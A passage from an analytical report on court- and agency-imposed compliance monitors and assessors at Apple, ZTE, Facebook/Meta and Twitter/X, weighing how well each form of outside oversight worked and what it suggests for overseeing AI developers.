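In late 2009 and early 2010, Apple negotiated simultaneously with five large publishers as it prepared to open an e-book store. The Justice Department and 33 states and territories sued Apple and the publishers, alleging that they had conspired to raise prices. The publishers settled. Apple went to trial in New York, and in July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that it had organised the conspiracy. An appeal court upheld the finding in 2015, and the Supreme Court refused to hear Apple's challenge, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

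The government asked for a ten-year monitor with power to check Apple's compliance with the whole judgment. Cote said she would rather rely on a "vigorous in-house antitrust enforcement program" and gave Apple a chance to show that it had one (Bromwich, 2014, *Report of the External Compliance Monitor*). Apple replied that it had hired two experienced antitrust lawyers and was planning annual training and regular audits. Cote was not persuaded, pointing out that neither Eddy Cue, the executive responsible for Apple's content deals, nor his in-house lawyer could remember any antitrust training. She ordered a monitor, but for two years instead of ten, and only to review Apple's antitrust policies, procedures and training.

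Her injunction of September 2013 also required a committee of outside directors to appoint a full-time antitrust compliance officer who did not already work for Apple. The officer would report to the committee, run the training and a yearly audit, and tell the government within seven days about any credible sign of a violation. These terms were much more specific than the "sufficient resources and authority" in Boeing's agreement.

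Companies usually nominate their own monitors, but in Apple's case the government nominated the candidates. Apple could object to them but could not propose anyone without the government's consent. In October 2013 Judge Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer whose earlier monitorships had all come from voluntary settlements.

### The fight over interviews, lawyers and fees

Apple and Bromwich clashed within days. He was supposed to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment. Apple took this to mean he should wait until then, but Bromwich asked to interview directors within six days. He said private conversations with Cote had given him the impression that he should "get off to a fast start".

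He also came to believe that Apple was using its outside lawyers as a shield. He wrote to Tim Cook, the chief executive, and to the directors, urging them to deal with his team directly. By his account, no organisation he had monitored before had hired outside lawyers to deal with his team. But those organisations had agreed to a monitor, whereas Apple was still appealing against the judgment and had good reason to keep its lawyers involved.

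Bromwich proposed to charge $1,100 an hour plus a 15 percent administrative fee. He also proposed $1,025 an hour for a colleague who knew antitrust law, which was not his own field. He billed $138,432 for the first two weeks. Apple had to pay, but the government approved the terms. A mediator later helped the two sides agree on $1,000 an hour for Bromwich.

In December 2013 Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship. Bromwich answered Apple's criticisms in a written declaration, which the Justice Department filed with its own brief against Apple. Apple then asked Cote to remove him for bias. She refused both requests in January 2014 but confirmed that employees could have a lawyer present at interviews. She had already dropped a plan to meet Bromwich privately every month.

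### What the appeal court allowed

In February 2014 an appeal court let the monitorship continue, but only after the government had accepted a narrow reading of Bromwich's job. He could assess whether Apple's compliance programme was appropriate and how the company communicated it to staff, and he could demand only documents and interviews relevant to the programme. He could not investigate whether staff were obeying antitrust law, but he had to pass on any evidence of a violation that he came across.

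This seriously restricted Bromwich's role as Apple's monitor. Volkswagen's monitor certified a compliance programme and also audited whether the company was doing what its civil decree required, but Bromwich had no equivalent auditing job.

In *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich, but the judges called it "the opposite of best practice" for a court's own appointee to submit evidence together with one side's brief. They described the fee arrangement, under which Bromwich negotiated his pay with Apple's opponents, as "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". But Apple had not appealed the terms of the injunction in this case, so the court could not change them. The court held that the code of conduct for federal judges applied to Bromwich, and that he had to respect the role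 of Apple's lawyers.

Judge Jesse Furman joined the ruling but wrote separately to fault Apple. The injunction gave the company ten days to take a complaint about the monitor to the government, and the complaint would go to Cote if the two sides couldn't settle it. Apple mostly didn't use this process. It waited until the 90 days were nearly over to tell Cote that Bromwich had started too early, and it took almost two months to complain to her about his hourly rate. Furman suspected that prompt objections would have prevented much of the fight. His account is convincing because Cote resolved the complaints about lawyers and fees fairly quickly once she heard them.

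### What Bromwich found

Relations improved in February 2014, after Apple changed its main in-house contact and some of its outside lawyers. Until then Bromwich had held only brief interviews, mostly with lawyers. By October he had spoken to Cook, Cue and several other senior executives but still could not get a meeting with the heads of design and marketing (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014, *The Apple e-book antitrust monitor finally got his sit-down with Tim Cook*). Employees told Bromwich that Apple's culture was about "doing the right thing", though they didn't always know what that meant under antitrust law.

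Apple began the two-year monitorship with almost no formal antitrust procedures. By the end, Bromwich (2015), in *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, judged that its procedures were "reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations", at least on paper. About 10,000 employees had taken an online course. Live training had moved into small conference rooms, where trainers used examples from Apple's own business and staff asked more questions. Executives said they discussed antitrust more often when planning new ventures, and some had asked for extra training for their teams. Much of the evidence for these last two changes came from the executives themselves, in interviews at the very end of the monitorship.

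Bromwich could not find out whether the new procedures worked. Apple did not tell him whether anyone had used its procedure for investigating possible violations, and it refused to share the conclusions of its own study of where it was most at risk of breaking antitrust law. Apple sometimes claimed legal privilege and sometimes argued that he was exceeding his authority. It even resisted giving him basic information about how it had handled antitrust questions over Apple Music, although its handling appeared to reflect well on the company. All the directors he interviewed in the final week knew about these refusals, but apparently none thought they were responsible for stopping them.

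Bromwich also had doubts about the position of the compliance officer, Deena Said. He considered her able and diligent, and gave her much of the credit for the recent progress. But her manager was Apple's chief compliance officer, although she reported to the directors' committee every quarter. Bromwich had recommended that a director conduct her performance review, that Apple consider letting the committee set her pay, and that she get full information about unannounced products. Apple objected to all three and agreed only to consult the committee's chair about the review and the pay. Cote had ordered an outside hire with direct access to the board, which is more than most staffing mandates require, but Apple's managers still had considerable influence over the officer's career.

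### Why the term ended

Cote could have extended the monitorship a year at a time. In October 2015 she asked both sides for their views, and neither wanted an extension. The U.S. Department of Justice (2015), writing with the states, told her that the decision had not been easy because Apple "never embraced a cooperative working relationship" with Bromwich, and that the company's delays had made him spend much more time and money than the job needed. But Apple had adopted most of his more than 100 recommendations, and the government gave that more weight than the difficulty of getting the company to do so.

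The government was also reassured that Apple had to keep the post of antitrust compliance officer at least until the judgment expired in three years. As an Apple employee, the officer had the advantage of being able to see privileged material that the company had kept from Bromwich. But the government admitted in the same letter that it shared some of Bromwich's reservations about the officer's authority and independence, though it was encouraged by recent changes at Apple meant to address them.

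Apple acknowledged that relations had been "rocky at times" and maintained that it had asserted its legal rights in good faith. In *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, Cote (2015) let the monitorship's term expire and credited the injunction and the monitorship with making Apple entirely revamp its compliance programme.

### What a monitor can get from a company that resists

Bromwich got Apple to write procedures, improve its training and involve senior executives, partly by sending back drafts several times until they were good enough. It also helped that his reports went to a judge who could extend his term and the public could read redacted versions, so Apple couldn't hide a refusal to answer his questions. HSBC's customers, by contrast, never saw Cherkasky's reports.

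Apple's monitor got very little evidence about the company's conduct. The appeal court had barred him from investigating it, and Apple's objections kept him from seeing much of how the compliance programme ran. As a result, nobody outside Apple could tell whether the programme worked. The injunction also banned the contract terms that Apple had used in the conspiracy, and that ban probably did more than any training course to prevent a repeat.

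By resisting its monitor, Apple got a lower hourly rate and a narrower investigation, and it avoided an extension. It had to pay for the extra hours of work this caused, but Bromwich's fees were never a hardship for a company of its size. A company that can afford good lawyers may reasonably conclude that fighting a monitor is worthwhile, unless the judge is prepared to extend the monitorship by a year for each year of obstruction.

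### ZTE's guilty plea and first monitor

In March 2017, ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to ship American goods to Iran illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. It would pay about $892 million to three agencies and serve three years' probation, during which an independent monitor would review its export compliance programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The court in Dallas appointed James Stanton as monitor, according to DatacenterDynamics' *US judge ends ZTE's five-year probation*.

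If ZTE broke its settlement with the Commerce Department, it would owe another $300 million and could lose access to American exports for seven years. The settlement also required ZTE to answer the department's questions truthfully, according to the *Order Activating Denial Order* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that handles export controls.

ZTE told the department that it had disciplined employees involved in the violations, but according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018), it had paid them bonuses. This was a much worse sign than a missed deadline or a badly drafted policy, because a compliance programme depends heavily on what happens to people who break the rules.

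In April 2018 the Commerce Department activated the ban. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and by early May it had stopped its major operations. On 13 May President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, announced he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business. Thompson Hine reports that law enforcement and intelligence officials had advised against it.

### The coordinator inside the company

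ZTE signed a new settlement that June. The total penalty was $1.761 billion, but this included $361 million that the company had already paid. The other terms were:

- ZTE had to pay $1 billion before the department would lift the ban;
- it had to put $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years, which the department could take if ZTE broke the agreement;
- it had to replace the entire board and senior leadership of both the parent company and a subsidiary;
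- the department could impose a new ban if ZTE committed further violations in the next ten years.

For ten years, ZTE also had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators "selected by and answerable to" the Commerce Department. They would check its compliance with export law in real time, according to AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. The settlement also required nine audit reports, JD Supra notes. In August 2018 the department chose Roscoe Howard, a former prosecutor, as coordinator. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) promised that he would have "unprecedented access" throughout the company and its subsidiaries worldwide. Howard's role is a fairly close precedent for the government evaluators that some proposals would place inside AI developers, except that ZTE paid for him.

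The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid. The Express Tribune reported that some members of Congress had tried to block the deal, citing warnings from intelligence agencies that ZTE threatened national security.

Stanton also stayed on, so ZTE now had one overseer for the court and another for the Commerce Department. Compliance Week's *The ZTE Department of Commerce monitor* described the arrangement as uncharted waters. The false statements also added two years to ZTE's probation, according to TelecomTV's *ZTE finally exits the longest corporate probation period in US history*.

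### The 2022 hearing and the bribery investigation

In March 2022, a week before ZTE's probation was due to end, Judge Ed Kinkeade held a hearing on a possible violation. Prosecutors in Georgia had charged a former ZTE research director and a university professor with visa fraud. The two had allegedly brought Chinese researchers to the United States on visas sponsored by the university, when the researchers were really going to work for ZTE.

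Kinkeade found ZTE legally responsible for the former director's conduct but took no further action, Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling* reports. The probation had lasted five years, the maximum for a felony, so he could not extend it. ZTE's shares rose by as much as 27 percent in Hong Kong. Senator Rubio (2022) complained that Kinkeade had seemed unconvinced of ZTE's commitment to reform.

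Stanton's job ended with the probation, but Howard, the Commerce Department's coordinator, was due to serve another six years. The visa scheme is only weak evidence against either of them. Neither was responsible for checking visas, and the scheme allegedly ran from at least 2014 to 2018, mostly before Stanton was appointed and almost entirely before Howard was.

In 2025 the Justice Department continued investigating whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win contracts in South America and elsewhere. A source cited in Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025) said the latest known bribe was in 2018. The Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to consider whether ZTE had broken the 2018 settlement. Another source said ZTE might have to pay $2 billion or more; its profit the year before was $1.16 billion. *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ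 over foreign bribery allegations* (Rubenfeld, 2025) reports that ZTE confirmed it was in talks with the Justice Department and promised to "resolutely defend its rights".

In August 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a separate penalty of $188,491 against ZTE and Hytera, another Chinese equipment maker (*Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order*, 2026). This is a small fraction of what ZTE has already paid.

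ZTE gives an upbeat account of its export compliance in *首席出口管制合规官致业务合作伙伴的季度通讯稿* (2026), a newsletter for business partners covering the second quarter. It describes revised compliance manuals and a review of warning signs in ZTE's export business. ZTE has also begun selling its compliance software to other Chinese companies, including a sportswear brand and a car maker. The newsletter gives no figures for blocked shipments or violations found, so readers can't tell whether the manuals and software work.

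### Two kinds of resistance

| | Apple's monitor | ZTE's coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose | A judge, from the government's nominees | The Commerce Department |
| Who paid | Apple, on terms the government approved | ZTE |
| Term | Two years | Ten years |
| What the overseer checked | Antitrust policies, procedures and training | Compliance with American export law |
| Access | Relevant documents and interviews, which Apple often refused or delayed | Access promised across the whole group |
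| Who received the findings | The judge, the government, Apple and, in edited form, the public | The Commerce Department |
| Threat behind the order | A longer monitorship or contempt of court | A new export ban and the loss of $400 million |

The coordinator's powers were much better suited to finding misconduct than Bromwich's. An overseer with Bromwich's limits could have approved ZTE's disciplinary policy without learning about the bonuses. Apple's open hostility was easier to deal with in one respect, because a judge could rule on each dispute. ZTE had given the government false assurances, which an overseer can discover only by checking the company's statements against its records.

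It is harder to say whether the coordinator changed ZTE's conduct. By December 2025 the Commerce Department had not reimposed the ban, which suggests it had found no export violation it considered serious enough to justify doing so. But the department might also have hesitated to use such a drastic penalty. The 2018 ban halted ZTE, a large company, within weeks, and the White House then intervened to rescue it. Like the first, a second ban would hurt American suppliers such as Qualcomm and could become part of a trade dispute with China.

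The department can more readily threaten to take the $400 million in escrow, because doing so wouldn't stop ZTE's factories or deprive Qualcomm of a customer. ZTE doesn't get the money back until the ten years end in 2028.

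## Assessors and privacy staff at Facebook and Twitter under federal orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal agency for consumer privacy, has usually required much less oversight than the Commerce Department imposed on ZTE. Its major privacy orders last 20 years and require the company to hire an outside assessor, who typically reports every two years. Facebook and Twitter both accepted such orders, and the FTC later accused both of breaking them.

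### Facebook's 2012 order

Facebook's first order settled allegations that it had misled users about how private they could keep their information. One FTC commissioner dissented because the settlement let the company expressly deny the allegations, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Facebook had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and obtain an outside assessment within 180 days, then another every two years for 20 years, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported.

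David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the auditors doing these assessments would make sure that Facebook and Google, which had a similar order, kept the commitments in their privacy policies. His colleague Jim Kohm said the FTC didn't want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures". Facebook's first assessor found that the company's privacy programme met or exceeded the order's requirements.

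### How an assessor missed Cambridge Analytica

PwC, one of the firms from the foreclosure review, assessed Facebook for the two years to February 2017. It concluded that the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" throughout, according to the Associated Press' *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018). But during that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data from the developer of a personality quiz. The developer had gathered information about people who took the quiz and their Facebook friends, as Renda reported for Courthouse News. Facebook did not tell the affected users until 2018.

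PwC could reach its conclusion partly because the orders set a loose test. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, compared the assessments of Facebook and Google with what FTC officials had promised. The orders required a programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and a company can have such a programme and still misuse data.

Facebook and Twitter then chose a kind of audit called an attestation, in which managers write statements (management assertions) about the company's controls and the assessor gives an opinion on those statements. Facebook's managers also developed the criteria on which its privacy programme was based. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high jump over a bar that the jumper had designed.

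Google's assessor tested seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy programme, employees working on it, a risk assessment process and contracts with third parties capable of protecting privacy. The assessor looked for some evidence of each, such as privacy training for some employees or a form for managers to complete when a privacy issue arose. Gray illustrates the weakness of this approach with passwords. An assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a security auditor tries to set up access with a weak one.

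A test like that could easily miss the Cambridge Analytica affair. The quiz developer collected data through the access Facebook gave apps, then broke Facebook's rules by passing it on. An assessor could confirm that the rules existed without finding out what developers did with the data. Gray faulted the assessors for not mapping where consumers' information went and not analysing whether the company had violated its order. Managers are also unlikely to write assertions about problems they have overlooked, and Gray found that most FTC privacy cases arise from such oversights or from poor disclosure. Facebook did know about the Cambridge Analytica problem, so a better assessor would have needed to find something the company had a reason to play down.

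Gray had only heavily redacted reports and could not see the assessors' contracts with the companies, so PwC may have tested more than the public text shows. But internal emails obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018) show FTC officials complaining that PwC's 2015 report did not demonstrate how Facebook had dealt with the effect of acquisitions on its privacy programme. They raised similar concerns about the 2017 report. The objections were reasonable, since Facebook had bought WhatsApp in 2014, but they concerned a different gap from the one Cambridge Analytica exposed.

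A commentary published by the IAPP argued that such orders had become "box-checking exercises" that protected nobody's privacy, though it credited the FTC with helping to shape the privacy profession. The orders probably led companies to hire privacy staff and write procedures, but the FTC had little evidence that the new staff and procedures changed how companies handled data.

### The $5 billion order of 2019

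The FTC reopened its investigation in March 2018. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much stricter order, again without admitting the allegations. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020.

The new order gave privacy staff some protection from the chief executive. According to the FTC, Facebook had to designate compliance officers, and only a new privacy committee of the board could approve or remove them. Apple's antitrust compliance officer had much less protection, because her manager was another Apple executive. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and the compliance officers each had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied with the order, and every year that the company complied with the whole order. They faced personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate.

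The order also required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it, and let the FTC demand documents and testimony as if it were in a lawsuit (FTC 2019). If an incident compromised the data of 500 or more users, the company had to send documentation of it to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days, according to the law firm Hunton. The assessor now had to gather and test evidence independently rather than rely primarily on managers' statements, and reported to the board's privacy committee every quarter. The FTC reused many of these terms in its 2022 order against Twitter.

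| | Facebook, 2012 | Facebook, 2019 | Twitter, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required staff | Employees to run the privacy programme | Compliance officers approved by a board committee | Qualified employees to run the programme, and a senior officer or team of up to five for decisions about data |
| Protection from dismissal | None specified | Only the committee can remove them | None specified |
| Basis of the assessment | Largely criteria and statements from managers | The assessor's own evidence | The assessor's own evidence |
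| Who certifies compliance | No personal certificate required | The chief executive and compliance officers, quarterly and yearly | A senior manager or officer, yearly |

In the 2019 settlement, the FTC released Facebook, its officers and its directors from all claims that they had violated the 2012 order. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who dissented, objected that this was a "legal shield" covering a wide range of conduct that the complaint did not address. He said he could find no other FTC order with a release as broad.

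The release did not stop shareholders from suing Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders for $8 billion. They alleged that the board had failed to supervise compliance with the 2012 order. The defendants settled in July 2025, the day after a former director, Jeffrey Zients, testified in a Delaware court. Zients denied that the company had agreed to the FTC's fine to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg and Meta reach settlement seeking $8 billion* (2025). The two sides did not disclose the terms that day. The case ended in a settlement, so the court never decided how closely directors must supervise compliance with a consent order.

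### The 2023 allegations against Meta

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had "repeatedly violated its privacy promises" and was still breaching its obligations. The FTC drew on the work of the new assessor, who had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that the agency thought posed "substantial risks to the public". The agency had got nothing as useful from PwC's earlier reports, which is fairly good evidence that changing the assessor's instructions made a difference.

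The FTC wanted to rewrite the order to stop Meta from making money from young users' data and to limit its use of facial recognition, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. The new terms could also stop Meta from training AI on minors' data, according to Yuan and Swift's *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

Meta's spokesperson called the allegations "without merit", according to a news report relayed by Binance's *Judge Denies Meta's Bid to Force FTC into Court Over Privacy Settlement*. The company also argued that the FTC had no authority to change the settlement. The FTC (2024) rejected that argument in January 2024, and Meta (2024) filed its formal response in April.

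Most of the dispute since then has been about who may decide it. A federal judge ruled in November 2023 that his court had no jurisdiction over the FTC's order. In May 2025 an appeals court reversed that ruling because the order was attached to the settlement the trial court had approved, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025). The trial judge then paused the case from August to December 2025, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). Meta's separate lawsuit challenging the FTC's proceeding on constitutional grounds was also on hold.

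Meta renewed its request to block the FTC in February 2026. The government replied that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law lets the agency modify its own orders, subject to later review by an appeal court (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)). At a hearing in November, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that only the court could oversee the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Meta reached a separate settlement with the states in 2026, but nobody had ruled on whether the FTC's allegations were true three and a half years after it made them.

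### Twitter's 2011 and 2022 orders

Twitter accepted its first order in March 2011, after hackers got into its internal systems. It had to run an information security programme, obtain an outside assessment every two years for ten years, and not mislead users about privacy and security.

In May 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Twitter of breaking that order. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter had targeted ads using email addresses and phone numbers that users provided to secure their accounts. Twitter had disclosed the practice itself in October 2019. It paid $150 million and accepted a new 20-year order without admitting the allegations.

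The order, attached to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), depends heavily on the people who carry it out. Before introducing any new product or practice that used personal information, Twitter had to assess the risks and, if they were material, write a full privacy review. The review had to list the safeguards Twitter had decided not to adopt and explain why. The company also had to test its networks for vulnerabilities every four months and report to the FTC within 30 days of discovering that an incident had exposed the data of 250 or more users.

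The order required "qualified" employees for this work but set no minimum number, no budget and no deadline for replacing anyone who left. It did not require the company to have a chief privacy officer or chief information security officer.

The order was stricter about Twitter's assessor. The FTC had to approve the firm, which could not base any finding primarily on managers' statements and had to explain why its evidence was sufficient. The firm also had to give the FTC its working documents on request and could not withhold them as confidential or legally privileged. But only the first assessment went to the FTC automatically, and Twitter could keep the later ones until the agency asked for them.

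### The departures of late 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, five months after the order took effect, and became its only director. Twitter had no general counsel from that day. In early November it laid off about half of its employees. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on 9 November, and the chief privacy officer resigned the next day.

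David Roque of Ernst & Young, the firm Twitter had hired as its assessor, later testified that many of the executives who knew the privacy and security programmes had left, along with "the entire internal audit team" and the compliance staff. An engineer testified that layoffs and other cost-cutting had impaired the company's ability to ensure that it used contact details only for the purpose it had collected them for, according to *Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling*. Almost the same failure had led to the $150 million penalty. According to a government filing quoted in the same article, nobody was responsible for about 37 percent of the privacy programme.

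The testimony shows that the company became less able to comply, but not that it misused contact details again. The FTC would also have had some difficulty proving a breach from the departures alone, because the order didn't specify how many people the work required. A rule requiring a named owner for each control would have been easier to enforce.

The Twitter order's internal checks also depended on someone at the company being able to check Musk. The order required quarterly reports to the board on the privacy programme, but Musk was the board's only member. Unlike Facebook's order, it did not protect privacy staff from dismissal. Facebook's protection relied on a committee of independent directors, however, and would not have helped much at Twitter, which had no independent directors.

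In late 2022 Musk invited journalists to examine Twitter's internal records. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told Congress in February 2024 that he had directed employees to give the journalists full access, but that long-serving security staff had restricted it to protect users' data. The episode is some evidence that experienced staff who are still employed can prevent a violation even when their chief executive wants something else.

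### The claim of harassment

In July 2023 Musk's company, now called X Corp., asked a federal court in California to end the order and stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. The company argued that the investigation had "spiraled out of control and become tainted by bias" and said the FTC had sent 16 demand letters since the takeover, according to Fortune (2023). X's 2026 petition refers to more than 200 letters in one passage and more than 200 individual demands for information in another. The figure probably refers to individual demands.

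X objected most strongly to a December 2022 letter in which the FTC asked the company to identify every journalist with access to its internal files, and named four of them. X regards the request as an attack on free speech. The FTC had a legitimate reason to ask who could see users' private information, but it could have asked about access to data first, and about individual journalists only if the answers gave it reason to.

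X's other main complaint concerned the assessor. Roque testified that he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before the work started. The agency had given Ernst & Young a list of procedures it expected and conveyed that it expected the firm to find deficiencies. He understood that the FTC would follow up "very significantly" if the report lacked certain findings. Ernst & Young resigned in early 2023.

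In its *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), the Justice Department asked the court to reject X's request and, according to Lexology, said the claims of bias and interference were false. The FTC had seen PwC clear Facebook, so it had good reason to specify what an assessor should test. But if officials also told Ernst & Young what to find, they made its assessment less credible, just as New York's banks made their consultants' reports less credible by getting them softened.

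In November 2023 Judge Thomas Hixson ruled that his court "lacks the power" to relieve X of its obligations because the FTC had issued the order itself, according to Insurance Journal (2023). He also refused to excuse Musk from questioning, but did not decide whether the FTC had harassed the company. The appeal court in Meta's case later took a broader view of what a trial court can oversee, so companies under these orders still have some reason to test whether a trial court can grant relief.

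### Whether the order still binds X

The order applies to Twitter and its "successors and assigns". Twitter merged into X Corp. in March 2023, and *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) describes X as Twitter's "successor in interest". In May 2026, X petitioned the FTC as the company bound by the order. The order therefore still applies to X, and will until at least May 2042 unless the FTC changes it.

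The order's effect on X's new owners is less clear. Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired X in 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in 2026. The terms on privacy staff and assessments extend to businesses that X controls but don't mention its parent companies, so buying X would not by itself place xAI or SpaceX under those terms. Either might become a successor if it absorbed X Corp., but X was still filing in its own name after both deals and described the other two as part of its "family of companies".

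The order can still affect xAI indirectly. X must assess the privacy risks before starting a new practice that gives another company access to users' personal information, such as sharing private data to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. But the order excludes information that users intend to make public, so it probably doesn't restrict training on public posts.

X has petitioned the FTC to cancel the order or end it by 31 December 2026. It argues, among other things, that the people responsible for the old violations have left. X includes the chief privacy officer and the chief information security officer among them, although earlier in the petition it says these two executives oversaw compliance. In 2023 the government had treated their departure as a reason to investigate.

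X has better evidence from its new assessor, FTI Consulting, which reviewed the two years to May 2025. According to the petition, FTI tested the full set of controls and found no material noncompliance. That suggests X rebuilt at least part of what it had lost. But the FTI report is confidential, and the favourable findings X quotes don't cover the months when the senior officers left.

X also cites a January 2026 ruling by a California appeals court that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed its use of contact details for advertising. That ruling came in a private lawsuit under state law, and Twitter had given up its right to challenge the validity of the FTC's order when it settled.

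X estimates that complying with the order has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022. Lawyers and auditors account for $15.6 million, and the rest is the value of about 13,000 hours of staff time. Over four years, those hours amount to fewer than two full-time employees, so it is hard to accept X's claim that the order seriously diverts engineers from developing AI. The FTC may still be sympathetic to the claim, because the Trump administration has told it to reconsider orders that burden AI, and it has already withdrawn one against the writing service Rytr.

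Twelve states led by Iowa supported the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). EPIC (2026) and 14 other groups opposed it. Senator Markey's office (2026) also opposed it in a letter, warning that companies could escape supervision by changing their names. The FTC (2026) took public comments until 2 July and said it would then vote. If the order continues into 2027, X will have to start preparing for its next assessment.

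## Meta in 2026, with a monitor refused and an auditor approved

While the FTC and Meta argued over who could change the company's privacy order, state governments were suing Meta over harm to children. In August 2026, two courts ruled within three weeks of each other on whether an outsider would check Meta's safeguards for young users. A state judge in New Mexico refused to appoint a monitor, while a federal court in California approved a settlement that included an independent auditor.

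### What New Mexico asked for

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times through what it told, or failed to tell, young users about the risks of its platforms. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalties came to $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial in May, without a jury. He had to decide whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community that a court can order someone to end, and what Meta should do about it.

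New Mexico wanted the court to appoint a Child Safety Monitor, paid by Meta. The monitor would oversee compliance and vet complaints, according to KANW's *New Mexico Attorney General to propose mandated child safety protections* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* that the monitor would serve for at least five years. The monitor could investigate Meta's internal systems, take confidential reports from its staff and publish findings.

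Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, presented much of the state's case for this. Meta had improved its protections since the lawsuit began, but he pointed out that it could change them at any time. A court order would keep them in place, and a monitor could help ensure that Meta was reducing the harms. *Meta has ability to verify users' age, reduce CSAM* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Levine also wanted a yearly outside audit of Meta's age checks. The auditor would try to get around the checks and report the results to the monitor, the court and the public. This would have tested the safeguard itself, which the assessors under Facebook's first federal privacy order had mostly not done.

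A Meta compliance executive testified that court-ordered supervision would only slow the development of new child safety features, according to *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026). Instagram's data science director said a monitor could do more harm than good and that the platform already had key protections the state was asking for, according to *Meta begins defense in New Mexico social media remedies trial* (Swift, 2026). Both witnesses worked for Meta, but the worry about delay is reasonable if a monitor has to approve features before release, though much weaker if the monitor only tests them afterwards.

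The company's lawyers also called the five-year monitorship unprecedented. Biedscheid replied that he was well aware of that and was interested in what was workable, according to *Meta presses state witnesses on scope of New Mexico’s proposed monitorship* (Dinzeo, 2026). The monitorship was unusual for how much the monitor would have had to decide, not for its length, since ZTE's coordinator has a ten-year term.

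### Why the judge refused

Biedscheid ruled on 6 August, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), that Meta's platforms had helped create a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat young people; the state had asked for $3.7 billion. He also imposed many duties on Meta but denied the request for a monitor.

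His main objection was that the state had been "extremely vague" about what the monitor would check and what would count as compliance. He compared Meta to a polluting factory, where a monitor would normally measure the pollution and report whether it was within satisfactory levels. New Mexico's monitor would also have decided which pollutants to test, how much of each was acceptable, and whether the factory had to make something else.

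He also doubted that one monitor could be useful across such a wide order, which covers age checks, notifications, school materials and reports to the police. The state can instead give each part to an agency or outside expert that knows the subject. For example, he suggested that the state's education department could review the school materials.

Instead of appointing a monitor, Biedscheid tried to write duties specific enough that anyone could tell whether Meta had met them. Meta must report its progress on each duty by 30 June and 31 December every year for five years, and file the reports with the court. If it misses a requirement, the state can ask for penalties or further orders. If the parties keep returning to court over one requirement, he may still appoint a monitor or a special master (a court-appointed specialist) for that subject alone.

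The objection about standards is strong. A monitor with no fixed standard is making policy, and neither the company nor the judge can tell whether the monitor is right. Such a monitor would have been close to the Autocrat on Ford and Hess's scale. Apple fought its monitor for months over a far narrower job. Biedscheid was also uneasy about his own role, and said as the trial ended that he would not create an "overarching, new governmental mechanism", according to News From The States.

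But the vagueness was a fault in the state's proposal, and Biedscheid largely corrected it when he wrote his own list of duties. He could then have appointed a monitor to check only those duties. Even when duties are clear, someone has to measure compliance, and under this order Meta measures its own. His point about expertise is weaker, because a monitor can hire specialists, as Volkswagen's did.

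### Which duties an outsider can check

The state can check some of the duties with a few test accounts. Meta must not send most push notifications to under-18s between 10 pm and 7 am, or during school hours in term time. It has to hide like counts on posts from these users unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit their use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month.

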